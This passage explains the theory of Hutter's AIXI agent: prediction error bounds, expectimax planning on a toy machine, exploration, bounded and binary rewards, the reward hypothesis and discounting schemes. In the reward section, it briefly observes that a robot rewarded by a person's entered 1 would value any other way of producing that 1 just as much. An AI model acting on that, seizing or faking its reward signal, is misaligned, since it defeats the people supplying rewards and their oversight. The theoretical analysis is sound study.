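The logarithm of the ratio μ/ξ is at most K(μ) ln 2, however large n is. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its percepts, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each cycle. The expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared error in that cycle. The expected squared errors over all cycles therefore add up to at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2.

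For example, an error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the sum, so with a limit of 347 the expected number of errors of at least that size is at most about 34,700. Hutter's imagined agent lives for about four billion cycles, so it would make errors this large in fewer than one cycle in 100,000. The constant could worsen these figures, and a realistic world might need far more than 1,000 bits.

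There is also a bound on how many more wrong guesses the agent makes than someone who knows μ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that this number depends on how close the true probabilities are to one half. If the likelier bit always has a probability of at least 3/4 and K(μ) = 1,000, the expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most about 2,800, no matter how many steps the agent runs. When the probabilities are close to one half, the number can keep growing, but more slowly than the total number of guesses.

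These results limit the total error but not when it occurs. The same work calls the convergence fast because the total is finite, and slow because no computable function that shrinks to zero is a guaranteed limit on the remaining doubt. After a long run of 0s, for example, the program "print 0s until step one billion, then a 1" is still in the set. It is only a little longer than the program that prints 0s forever, because one billion is easy to describe. Doubt is therefore a little higher at a round number of steps than at a typical number of similar size.

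The theorem requires μ to be computable, and some such condition is unavoidable. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor's chance of a wrong guess is always at least one half. For the universal mixture this sequence is not computable, so it does not contradict the theorem. In some cases the condition is stricter than necessary. If a coin's probability of heads is an uncomputable number, the theorem does not cover it, but the mixture still learns to predict the tosses because computable coins can have probabilities arbitrarily close to that number.

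### From passive prediction to an agent

In Hutter's proof the actions are "pure spectators". The first inequality holds for every sequence of actions, and the later steps don't depend on how the agent chose them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes the same step as a reduction to sequence prediction. Once the policy is fixed, the loop between agent and environment produces one random sequence, and the agent is in effect predicting it. The bound of about 347 therefore also applies to AIXI's percepts, with the error now measured on the probability of the percept that arrives.

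The programs only read the actions and do not have to predict them, so complicated behaviour by AIXI does not weaken the guarantee. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a related task in which a learner repeatedly sees an input, predicts its label and is then shown the correct label. In their example, the learner tells black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complicated. If the learner treats the inputs as given, its errors on the labels add up to at most K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is the complexity of the rule. These are plain errors rather than squared ones, so for a 1,000-bit rule the limit is about 693 plus the constant. If the learner instead applies Solomonoff's prior to inputs and labels as one sequence, the sum of its errors can be infinite, even when every label is 0. AIXI uses the first method, with actions as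 the inputs and percepts as the labels.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar contrast between AIXI and a variant that also predicts its own actions. Their test environment returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the variant's probability for the whole record of correct percepts falls to zero, while AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number. An adversary picks the actions in this proof, and the variant might not choose them itself, so the failure may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the variant's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn deterministic environments.

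### Actions the agent never tries

The guarantee covers only the percepts that arrive, and these depend on the agent's actions. Suppose that in the toy machine P2 is the true environment, so that s gives a reward of 1/2 and t gives a reward of 1, and the agent takes s in every cycle. The first reward removes P3 and the second removes P4. From then on P1 has a posterior probability of 2/3 and P2 has 1/3. Both predict a reward of 1/2 after s, so the agent's predictions about s are perfect from cycle 3 on. But it still gives a probability of 2/3 to a reward of 0 after t, although the true reward is 1, and taking s again will not change that probability.

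None of this conflicts with Solomonoff's bound, since the agent makes no errors at all about the percepts it receives. The general result is on-policy convergence, meaning convergence for the policy that the agent follows. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the mixture,

$$V_\xi^\pi - V_\mu^\pi \to 0$$

with probability one as the history grows, if μ's probabilities add up to one. Here each V is the value of π from the present cycle on, calculated with the agent's beliefs in the first case and with the true environment in the second. The agent thus comes to know what its own way of acting is worth. *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that its model of the environment need not converge to the truth. In the toy example the false program P1 stays twice as probable as the true one forever.

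The gap matters because the agent has to compare each action with the alternatives, which may include actions it has never tried. In 2000 Hutter took the convergence of ξ to μ as a reason to be confident that AIXI's actions could come to match those of AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. By 2003 he said the convergence was not enough to establish this. In the toy example, AIμ would press t from the first cycle. Pressing t once would show the agent that doesn't know its environment which program is right, since a reward of 1 rules out P1 and a reward of 0 rules out P2. The value of that information depends on how many cycles the agent has left to use it.

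## Choosing an action from the predictions

AIXI calculates the value of an action by working backward from the last cycle, m, to the present. In cycle m there are no later rewards, so for each action the agent multiplies every possible reward by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the largest sum. That sum is the value of the history before cycle m, and the agent calculates it for every history that could occur. In cycle m − 1, each percept brings a reward and leads to a history that already has a value, so the agent adds the two before averaging. It repeats this for each earlier cycle until it reaches the present.

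In symbols, let h be the history before cycle t. The value of action a is

$$Q_t(h,a) = \sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h\,a)\,[\,r + V_{t+1}(h\,a\,e)\,],\qquad V_t(h)=\max_a Q_t(h,a),$$

where r is the reward in the percept e. The calculation starts from $V_{m+1}=0$, because rewards after the last cycle don't count. The name of the procedure, expectimax, comes from its alternation between expectations over percepts and maxima over actions. It is much older than AIXI. Hutter notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory already contains it as a special case.

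The one-line formula for AIXI is the same calculation written out in full. Substituting the expression for $V_{t+1}$ into the one for $V_t$, then $V_{t+2}$ into that, and so on, produces the alternating maxima and sums. The probabilities of successive percepts multiply to give the probability of the whole continuation, and the rewards collect in a single bracket. (Collecting them assumes that the probabilities of the next percept add up to one, which programs that stop producing percepts can prevent.)

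*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) points out that the predictions have to change during the search, because at each imagined point in the future the agent would know more than it does now. An imagined percept therefore eliminates programs just as a real one does.

### The toy machine from cycle 2

In cycle 1 with the previous section's toy machine, the agent took s and received 1/2, which left three programs. P1 has probability 4/7 and gives 1/2 after s and 0 after t. P2 has probability 2/7 and gives 1/2 after s and 1 after t. P4 has probability 1/7 and gives nothing more after either action.

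Suppose first that cycle 2 is the last. P1 and P2 both give 1/2 after s, and only P2 gives a reward after t, so

$$Q(s)=\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac37,\qquad Q(t)=\tfrac27\cdot 1=\tfrac27,$$

and the agent takes s.

Now suppose two cycles are left. If the agent takes s, it receives 1/2 with probability 6/7. P1 and P2 then remain, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and in the last cycle s is worth 1/2 and t is worth 1/3, so the agent would take s again. With probability 1/7 it receives 0, only P4 remains, and there is nothing more to gain. If the agent takes t instead, it receives 1 with probability 2/7. It then knows that P2 is running and can collect another 1. With probability 5/7 it receives 0, which leaves P1 and P4 with probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, and s is worth 2/5 in the last cycle. The totals are

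$$Q(s)=\tfrac67\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac17\cdot 0=\tfrac67,\qquad Q(t)=\tfrac27(1+1)+\tfrac57\left(0+\tfrac25\right)=\tfrac67.$$

With three cycles left, each bracket needs the value of the two cycles that follow. After s and a reward of 1/2, that value is 1. Taking s twice more would certainly bring 1, and trying t at that point has the same expected total, $\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12$. After t and a reward of 1, the agent can collect 1 twice. After t and a reward of 0, taking s twice has an expected total of 4/5. Hence

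$$Q(s)=\tfrac67\left(\tfrac12+1\right)=\tfrac97,\qquad Q(t)=\tfrac27(1+2)+\tfrac57\left(0+\tfrac45\right)=\tfrac{10}{7}.$$

| Cycles left | Value of s | Value of t | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 2/7 | s |
| 2 | 6/7 | 6/7 | tie |
| 3 | 9/7 | 10/7 | t |

The agent has the same beliefs in all three rows, which differ only in the number of remaining cycles. With three cycles left, the agent tries the action that it expects to yield less reward in the present cycle.

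The result depends on the order of the maxima and sums. An agent that had to fix its next three actions in advance would expect 3/7 from every s and 2/7 from every t, so its best sequence would be s, s, s, worth 9/7. Action t reaches 10/7 only because the agent sees the reward before choosing again. An agent that knew which program was running could expect even more, $\tfrac27\cdot3+\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac32=\tfrac{12}{7}$. Expectimax lies between these two cases because each choice can depend on the percepts received by then but not on later ones.

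The example takes the first action as given. If AIXI had planned from cycle 1 with four cycles to go, it would have started with t, which has a value of 7/4, rather than s, which has a value of 27/16. The rule assigns an action to every history, including those the agent would not have produced itself.

### Exploration without a separate rule

Trying t is exploration, but no term in the formula rewards the agent for exploring. The agent explores only when the information is useful enough to raise its expected total reward. If P1 is the true program, trying t once loses the agent the 1/2 that s would have given. If P2 is the true program, switching to t gains an extra 1/2 in this cycle and in every later one. With k cycles left, trying t is therefore better than never trying it if k times the probability of P2 exceeds the probability of P1. P1 is twice as probable as P2, so the agent needs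 at least three cycles.

The odds depend on the programs' lengths. If P2's code were d bits longer than P1's, the odds would be $2^d$ to one. If d were 10, the agent would try t only with more than 1,024 cycles left. With $2^{32}$ cycles left, the lifetime that Hutter imagines, it would try t only if d were at most 31.

Other agents explore because their designers add a rule for it. Kim and Lee's agent does no planning. It learns to predict its total future reward after each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. With two actions and τ = 0.1, it takes the one that looks worse in 5% of cycles, however much it has learned. In the toy machine, AIXI with three cycles left would take t once and never return to it after a reward of 0. Another common addition is a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations.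 Genewein and colleagues contrast AIXI with such agents because it explores only where it expects the result to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. An agent with a bonus for unpredictability would keep receiving it while watching a screen of endless coin tosses, but AIXI would gain nothing from watching unless the tosses affected its rewards.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes AIXI's balance between exploring and collecting known rewards as Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward under the agent's own prior. Hutter (2000) went further in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, suggesting that most if not all problems with this balance vanish if the horizon is long enough or the prior general enough.

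The toy machine fits that suggestion, because a wrong try loses a reward of 1/2 only once, and a long future can make up for it. The earlier example of the button that may be a trap doesn't fit, because a wrong try there loses every later reward, so the possible loss grows with the horizon as fast as the possible gain. The agent that stayed away from the button with 100 cycles to go would also stay away with a million. Under some priors, AIXI never explores at all.

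### Choosing among whole policies

Hutter gives the rule in a second form, which compares complete policies. A deterministic policy π and a program q together produce one definite course of events, and so a definite total reward from cycle t to cycle m, written $V^{\pi q}_{t,m}$. In what Hutter calls the functional form, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\;\max_{\pi\,:\,\pi(e_{1:t-1})=a_{1:t}}\;\sum_{q\in Q_t}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{\pi q}_{t,m}.$$

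The condition under the second maximum admits only policies that would have taken the agent's past actions and that take $a_t$ next. The agent evaluates each of these policies against every consistent program in $Q_t$, sums the weighted results, and takes the next action of the policy with the highest sum. The version with alternating maxima and sums is called the iterative form.

With two cycles left, the toy machine has few enough policies to list. A policy consists of an action for cycle 2 and a reply to each reward that might follow it. The table gives the total reward of each policy with P1 and with P2. The total with P4 is always 0, so the reply to a reward of 0 after s makes no difference, and the table leaves it out.

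| Action in cycle 2 | Reply in cycle 3 | Total with P1 | Total with P2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | s after 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 6/7 |
| s | t after 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/7 |
| t | t after 1, s after 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 6/7 |
| t | s after 1, s after 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/7 |
| t | t after 1, t after 0 | 0 | 2 | 4/7 |
| t | s after 1, t after 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/7 |

The best policy that starts with s and the best one that starts with t are both worth 6/7, the values that expectimax gave.

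Hutter proves the agreement for cycles 2 and 3 and says that the general proof is analogous. The first step is to group the programs by the percepts they output, because programs that output the same percepts also give the same rewards. The sum over programs then becomes a sum over percepts, weighted by ξ. Next, what matters about a policy in these two cycles is its action $a_2$ and a function $a_3(\cdot)$ that gives a reply to each possible $e_2$. The functional form maximises over both, and

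$$\max_{a_2}\,\max_{a_3(\cdot)}\,\sum_{e_2}\sum_{e_3}(r_2+r_3)\,\xi(e_{1:3}\,\|\,a_1a_2\,a_3(e_2)) \;=\; \max_{a_2}\,\sum_{e_2}\,\max_{a_3}\,\sum_{e_3}(r_2+r_3)\,\xi(e_{1:3}\,\|\,a_1a_2a_3).$$

The maximum over replies can move inside the sum over $e_2$ because the reply to one percept does not affect the terms for the others. Choosing the best reply to each percept separately therefore gives the best function from percepts to replies. In the table, changing the reply to a reward of 1 after t affects only the total with P2, and changing the reply to a reward of 0 affects only the total with P1.

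Hutter prefers the functional form for theory and the iterative form for calculation. Suppose there are two actions, two possible percepts after each, and ten cycles left. There are $2^{1023}$ distinct policies, or about $10^{308}$, but expectimax has to examine only about a million sequences of actions and percepts. That number still grows exponentially with the horizon. Veness and colleagues note that a plain expectimax search takes time proportional to the number of possible action-percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon.

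Neither form specifies how to break ties, such as the one between s and t with two cycles left. To complete the definition, Hutter suggests taking the alphabetically first candidate, here s. Kim and Lee's agent breaks ties at random because the construction that lets it predict its own behaviour requires this.

When two actions tie, the agent has no preference between them, though their real outcomes may differ. If P2 is the true program, starting with t brings a total reward of 2 and starting with s brings 1. If P1 is true, t brings 1/2 and s brings 1. Near a tie, a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the choice, so AIXI may act differently from AIμ even when its estimates are almost perfect. Hutter proposes weighting such disagreements by the reward lost, which is small when the two values are close. He also assumes that the set of actions is finite, so that a best action exists.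 With infinitely many actions worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, there would always be a better one.

### Ordinary tasks in AIXI's form

To apply the rule to a familiar task, we have to decide what counts as an action, an observation and a reward. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits, the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. No observation is needed, because the agent can work out the bit from its guess and the reward.

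If the agent knows the probabilities, planning ahead doesn't help here, because its guesses don't affect the sequence and it learns each bit whether or not it guessed correctly. AIμ therefore always guesses the more probable bit, whatever the horizon, which is the best possible prediction scheme.

Hutter's error bound is weaker for AIXI than for direct prediction because the programs in AIXI's mixture do not have to reward exactly one of the two guesses. Some reward both and some reward neither. Suppose ξ gives a reward a probability of 0.1 after the guess 0 and 0.05 after the guess 1. The agent guesses 0, and if this is wrong, it eliminates only a tenth of the surviving weight, whereas an error made by predicting the most probable percept eliminates at least half. For an agent that looks one cycle ahead at a computable sequence of complexity K, Hutter could prove only that the number of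 errors is at most a constant times $2^K$. With K = 20 this is about a million times the constant, compared with a bound of roughly 20 for direct prediction. He suspected that the true number is also proportional to K, since he could not construct a sequence on which the agent does worse.

Searching for the minimum of an unknown function does require planning. In Hutter's example, the function has two inputs, 0 and 1, and its value at each is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all 16 such functions equally likely. In each cycle the agent submits an input and sees the value, and its reward is minus that value. Suppose it tries 0 first and gets 2. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will then submit 0 forever, because 2 is lower than the average of 2.5 it expects from input 1.

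Expectimax takes into account that a value of 1 at the other input would help in all later cycles. With k cycles left, staying with input 0 gives a sum of 2k. Trying input 1 once and then using the better input gives an expected sum of 2.5 + 1.75(k − 1), because the smaller of the two values is 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. The sums are equal at k = 3, and from k = 4 on the agent tries input 1. Hutter proved that the corresponding agent with a universal prior over functions tests every input if there are finitely many and the horizon is long enough.

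In a board game such as chess, the agent's moves are its actions and the opponent's replies are its observations. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Hutter pads short games with dummy moves so that all games have the same length, and treats an illegal move as a loss.

If AIμ knows that its opponent plays perfectly, only one reply in each sum has a nonzero probability, the one that is worst for the agent. Expectimax then becomes minimax, which chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Against a weaker opponent, the two can choose different moves. Suppose move L wins if the opponent replies badly and loses otherwise, while move R always leads to a draw. Minimax chooses R. If the opponent replies badly three times out of four, L has an expected reward of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so AIμ plays L.

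AIXI also has to learn the rules, and it cannot do so from a single game, because the only informative reward comes when the game is over. Hutter therefore considers a long series of games and sketches how learning might go. At first the agent loses every game. If illegal moves lose at once, it soon learns which moves are legal. It then learns which positions lose and which lead to those, and it prolongs losing games, since longer games mean fewer losses in the remaining cycles. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent will be good for it. Once it has learned all the rules, it plays minimax, or exploits the opponent's weaknesses if it has found any.

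Hutter calls this account informal and gives no bound on the number of games. For games that would take too long to learn this way, he suggests rewarding roughly the better half of the agent's moves as they happen, which provides about one bit of information per move.

### The whole history in place of a state

Common reinforcement learning methods use a model called a Markov decision process, in which the current state summarises everything relevant about the past. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that reasoning about the current state would be "much harder or impossible" if the whole history could influence it. Researchers often simplify further by assuming that the agent's observation reveals the state completely, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

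With this assumption, an agent can keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state and improve it whenever it returns to that state. The resulting policy needs no memory of how the agent got there. In practice the assumption often fails because the agent sees only part of the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists remedies including memory, estimates of the hidden state, and policies that depend on the history.

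AIXI uses its whole history to choose each action. Hutter points out that one can still write its rule as a Bellman equation, the standard equation for the value of a state, by treating each complete history as a state. But every history is longer than the one before, so no state occurs twice, and the agent cannot learn a state's value by returning to it. Its experience carries over to new situations only through the programs that are still consistent with its history.

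In the toy machine, the agent can't always choose the best action from the current observation alone. Every observation is the same, so a policy that depends only on the current observation has to take the same action each time. With three cycles left, the best policy is to take t once, then continue with t after a reward of 1 and switch to s after a reward of 0, which requires remembering the reward. P4 also breaks the usual assumption, because its reward for s changes after cycle 1 although nothing the agent observes has changed.

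Dropping the Markov assumption makes an agent harder to analyse as well as harder to compute. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that, without simplifications such as this one, it is difficult to prove that an agent is objectively optimal or that its behaviour converges. Kim and Lee mention a 2014 result of Hutter's that any environment of the general kind can be mapped to a Markov decision process with finitely many states, whose best policy is nearly optimal in the original environment. The result does not show how an agent could learn such a map from experience.

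## The reward inside each percept, and how rewards are added over time

The reward appears twice in AIXI's rule for choosing an action, once as part of the percept e, whose probability the agent works out from its programs, and once as the number r that the agent adds up. The observation appears only as part of the percept, so it affects AIXI's choices only by helping the agent predict rewards. AIXI is therefore indifferent between two futures that bring the same rewards, even if one shows it a sunset and the other a blank screen.

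Because of this double role, even a reward of 0 can be informative. When the agent with the toy machine tries t and receives 0, it learns that P2 is false and stops trying t.

In the simplest version of the theory, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum $r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m$, which Hutter calls its utility. AIXI has to infer from its history which situations bring rewards, because nobody gives it a reward function. The programmer of a chess engine, by contrast, can write "checkmate is worth 1" into the code.

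In 2000, when he still called the reward "credit", Hutter wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that designers usually know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. Separating the reward from the rest of the percept deals with the unknown utility function, because someone outside the agent can supply the rewards while it runs. Hutter expects people to be part of the environment eventually, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The agent has to learn from these people, who are free to learn from it or not.

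Suppose a person watches a robot tidy a kitchen and enters a 1 when satisfied. The robot receives the 1, not the person's satisfaction. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) compares a utility that depends only on percepts to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about the people themselves. Any other way of producing the 1 would serve the robot's aim equally well, a problem the next section examines.

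### The range of the rewards

Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative and never exceed a fixed maximum. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter, since doubling every reward doubles the value of every action and leaves the best one the same. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best action the same if the number of cycles is fixed and no program stops producing percepts.

The maximum does matter, because if rewards can be arbitrarily large, a short program can output one large enough to outweigh the program's small prior weight. A program of n bits has weight $2^{-n}$. The largest number that programs of up to n bits can compute grows faster than any computable function of n, so it overtakes $2^n$. Infinitely many programs therefore have a reward that, multiplied by their weight, is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms is infinite.

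de Blanc proves a general version of this result for any computable utility function that depends on percepts and has no upper limit. Evidence does not help, because for each extravagant program there is another that first reproduces the agent's history and then makes the same promise. If utility can also be arbitrarily negative, the expected total is undefined. Either way, the agent has no basis for comparing its actions. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves that for a computable utility function the expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded. One could instead shrink the class of hypotheses or use an uncomputable utility function, but de Blanc suggests that a bounded one may be the simplest solution. For AIXI, bounded rewards are enough if it counts finitely many cycles or gives the cycles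 weights with a finite sum.

### Whether two rewards are enough

Hutter suggests that even an agent that observes video images could manage with only the rewards 0 and 1. Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Australian National University, 2022), examines the drawbacks of this restriction. In the basic conversion, a reward of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward in that cycle stays the same.

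However, the agent may also use the exact reward to predict later rewards, and the conversion hides that information. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1. After a 0, every later reward is 1. After a 1/2, each later reward is 1 with probability 2/3. After a 1, that probability is 1/3. If the history records the first reward as a single bit, at least two of the three cases look the same, although their futures have different values. No environment with binary rewards can give all three histories their original values.

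Catt also proves that a suitable conversion exactly preserves values if neither the environment's percepts nor the agent's policy depends on past rewards. Markov decision processes meet the first condition, as do partially observable ones, in which the agent sees only some of the state. AIXI's policy generally does depend on past rewards, because AIXI learns from them. In the toy machine, where every observation is the same, an agent that ignored past rewards could learn nothing. Copying the exact reward into the observation would preserve the evidence, but the percept would still contain a number with many possible values.

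The abstract of Catt's thesis states that the choice of rewards has no effect on the agent's "limiting performance". For an agent like AIXI, Catt supports this with theorems about prediction. They show that a universal mixture keeps the property behind its convergence after converting the rewards to binary, so the agent still learns to predict. Catt leaves open whether an agent that is nearly optimal with binary rewards is also nearly optimal with the original ones.

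Another method sends each reward as several bits over several cycles. If the agent simply adds the bits, it can rank rewards in the wrong order. For example, 4 arrives as 1, 0, 0 and adds up to 1, while 3 arrives as 0, 1, 1 and adds up to 2. Giving each bit half the weight of the one before it fixes this but also changes how the agent weighs rewards over time.

### Whether a sum of rewards can express any goal

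Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that maximising the expected sum of a received number, the reward, can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If it is true, an agent that only seeks reward can in principle pursue any goal, as long as it receives the right rewards.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that yield different histories with given probabilities. Their first four conditions are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used for expected utility:

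- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B when the alternative outcome is the same.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

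Preferences that satisfy all four correspond to a utility function u on histories, and the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. The fifth axiom, which the authors call temporal γ-indifference, guarantees that a reward based on only the latest step is enough. Let x be one step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let h be the history that follows it. With the fifth axiom,

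$$u(xh) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h),$$

where r(x) is the reward for the step and γ(x), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of everything after it. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between their utilities but never reverse it.

Some ordinary preferences can't be expressed by giving each step a separate reward and adding the rewards up. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. If the dislike is strong enough, the diner will prefer pizza tomorrow unless they have pizza tonight. Tomorrow's reward would therefore have to depend on tonight's dish as well as tomorrow's.

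AIXI can still act on this diner's preferences, because the rewards in its environment may depend on the whole history, so a second pizza in a row can bring a smaller reward. With rewards of this kind, the first four axioms suffice. After each step, the agent receives the change in utility, $u(hx) - u(h)$, and these changes add up to the utility of the complete history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the hypothesis then holds trivially, but that calculating such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. For AIXI, whoever supplies the rewards would have to keep that memory.

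Results that assume Markov states do not carry over directly to AIXI, whose environment can depend on the whole history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about results on the reward hypothesis in general. Bowling and colleagues allow environments that depend on the whole history, but their reward has to depend on the latest step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) assumes Markov states in the environment as well. It shows that unless the preferences satisfy an additivity axiom, a sum of rewards may not be enough, and the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. AIXI's environment could apply this multiplier itself, because it can scale later rewards according to what has already happened.

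Bowling and colleagues discuss another such limitation that David Abel and colleagues identified. An environment has two states with two actions in each, and the goal is to choose different actions in the two states. No reward that depends only on the current state and action makes both acceptable policies better than the others. A reward based on the history can do so, by giving 1 whenever the action differs from the agent's last action in the other state. A positive result that assigns a suitable reward to every state is of little use to an agent whose every state is a complete history that never recurs.

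Even with rewards that depend on the history, the first four axioms exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single number cannot represent incomparable goals, as some philosophers consider justice and mercy to be. Limits on averages can also conflict with the axioms. Suppose a taxi may use at most 10 units of energy per trip on average and should be as fast as possible within that limit. A slow route uses 8 units and a fast one uses 16, so the taxi should take the slow route. If half of all trips are cancelled before they start, the fast route averages 8 units and becomes the better choice. This change in preference violates independence, because the chance of cancellation is the same for both routes.

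Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where a designer, rather than the agent, holds the preferences and may observe more than the agent does. This resembles Hutter's setup, in which people are part of the environment. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, a suitable reward signal exists, but the designer still has to work it out and send it to the agent.

### Giving rewards different weights

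So far every reward up to cycle m has counted equally, and no later reward has counted at all. A more general rule gives the reward in cycle k the weight $\gamma_k$. In cycle t the agent then maximises the expected value of

$$\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

If the weights have a finite sum and the rewards are bounded, this total is finite even for an agent that runs forever. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of cycles it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half or less.

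| Discount | Weight of cycle k | Effective horizon in cycle k | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | half of the remaining cycles | the designer knows when the agent will stop |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$, with γ below 1 | constant; 14 cycles if γ = 0.95 | the agent has the same chance of surviving each cycle |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k cycles | the agent should look as far ahead as it has lived |
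| Universal | $2^{-K(k)}$ | grows faster than any computable function | no computable limit on foresight is justified |

A fixed lifetime is the right choice if the designer knows m. Hutter notes that designers rarely do, because people decide how long to run an agent partly by how well it performs. Geometric discounting avoids the need for m and suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability γ. But γ is also an arbitrary choice, and it fixes how far ahead the agent effectively looks. An effective horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and for every fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one.

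A fixed horizon also limits exploration. In the toy machine, P2's rewards for t could make a trial worthwhile only over many cycles. With γ = 0.95, the present and all future cycles together weigh 20 times as much as the present one, so the agent tries t only if P1 is less than 20 times as probable as P2. If P2's code is ten bits longer than P1's, P1 is 1,024 times as probable and the agent never tries t. With the quadratic discount, the weight of the future relative to the present grows with each cycle, and from about cycle 1,024 on, a trial is better than never trying t. Hutter mentions a similar result for slot machines with unknown odds. With any fixed γ below 1, the best policy under the agent's beliefs can settle on an inferior slot machine forever.

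The quadratic discount is one of the power discounts, whose horizons all grow in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds them appealing because a person aged k years seldom plans for more than about the next k years. They also don't require a time scale to be chosen at the start. But he is uncomfortable building any such limit on foresight into a universal theory, and prefers the universal discount.

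The universal discount gives cycle k the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. By Kraft's inequality, these weights add up to at most one. Overall they fall very slowly, but unevenly. One billion is easy to describe, so a reward in cycle one billion counts for more than the same reward in a typical cycle nearby. The weights also depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine affects the agent's patience as well as its beliefs. Hutter favours this discount because a designer can use it to imitate the others, making the agent less patient by having the environment shrink its later rewards. Lattimore and Hutter describe a more radical version of this idea, which uses no discount and allows only environments whose rewards die away by themselves.

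### Agents that change their plans

In all four rows of the table, the weight of a reward depends on the cycle in which it arrives, not on when the agent plans. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls this time-consistent, since the agent never changes its mind about how much a given reward is worth. The alternative is to weigh rewards by how far away they are. Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they take the \$100 at once instead of waiting a day for the \$110.

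Such reversals can make an artificial agent postpone a reward forever. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward is (k − 1)/k if it collects in cycle k. An agent that always looks two cycles ahead sees that the reward will be slightly larger in the next cycle, so it plans to collect then. When that cycle comes, it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never collects. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 collects 4/5 in cycle 5, because waiting longer would increase the reward too little to offset the discounting.

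Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if the weights it uses later are proportional to its original weights for the same cycles. If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. An agent can look further ahead as it ages without contradicting its earlier plans, but only if its weights depend on the cycle number. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a discount that combines consistency with a growing horizon. Many game-playing programs are time-inconsistent because they search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter suspect that this seldom causes problems because few games reward endless delay.

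### The lazy agent

Letting the lifetime m grow without limit to avoid choosing a discount can go wrong, as Hutter shows with an example about work and holidays. In each cycle the agent either works, for a reward of 0, or takes a holiday, for a reward of 1. It has to earn its holidays first, and s consecutive cycles of work earn s² cycles of holiday.

Suppose the agent knows these rules and has a lifetime of 110 cycles. Its best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, which gives a total reward of 100. Splitting up the work is worse. If it alternates between 2 days of work and 4 days off, it collects only 72. In general it should work for s cycles, where

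$$s + s^2 = m.$$

An agent with a lifetime of 10,100 cycles should work for 100 days, which earns it a reward of 10,000. An agent that lives longer therefore spends a larger share of its life on holiday, but its holidays begin later.

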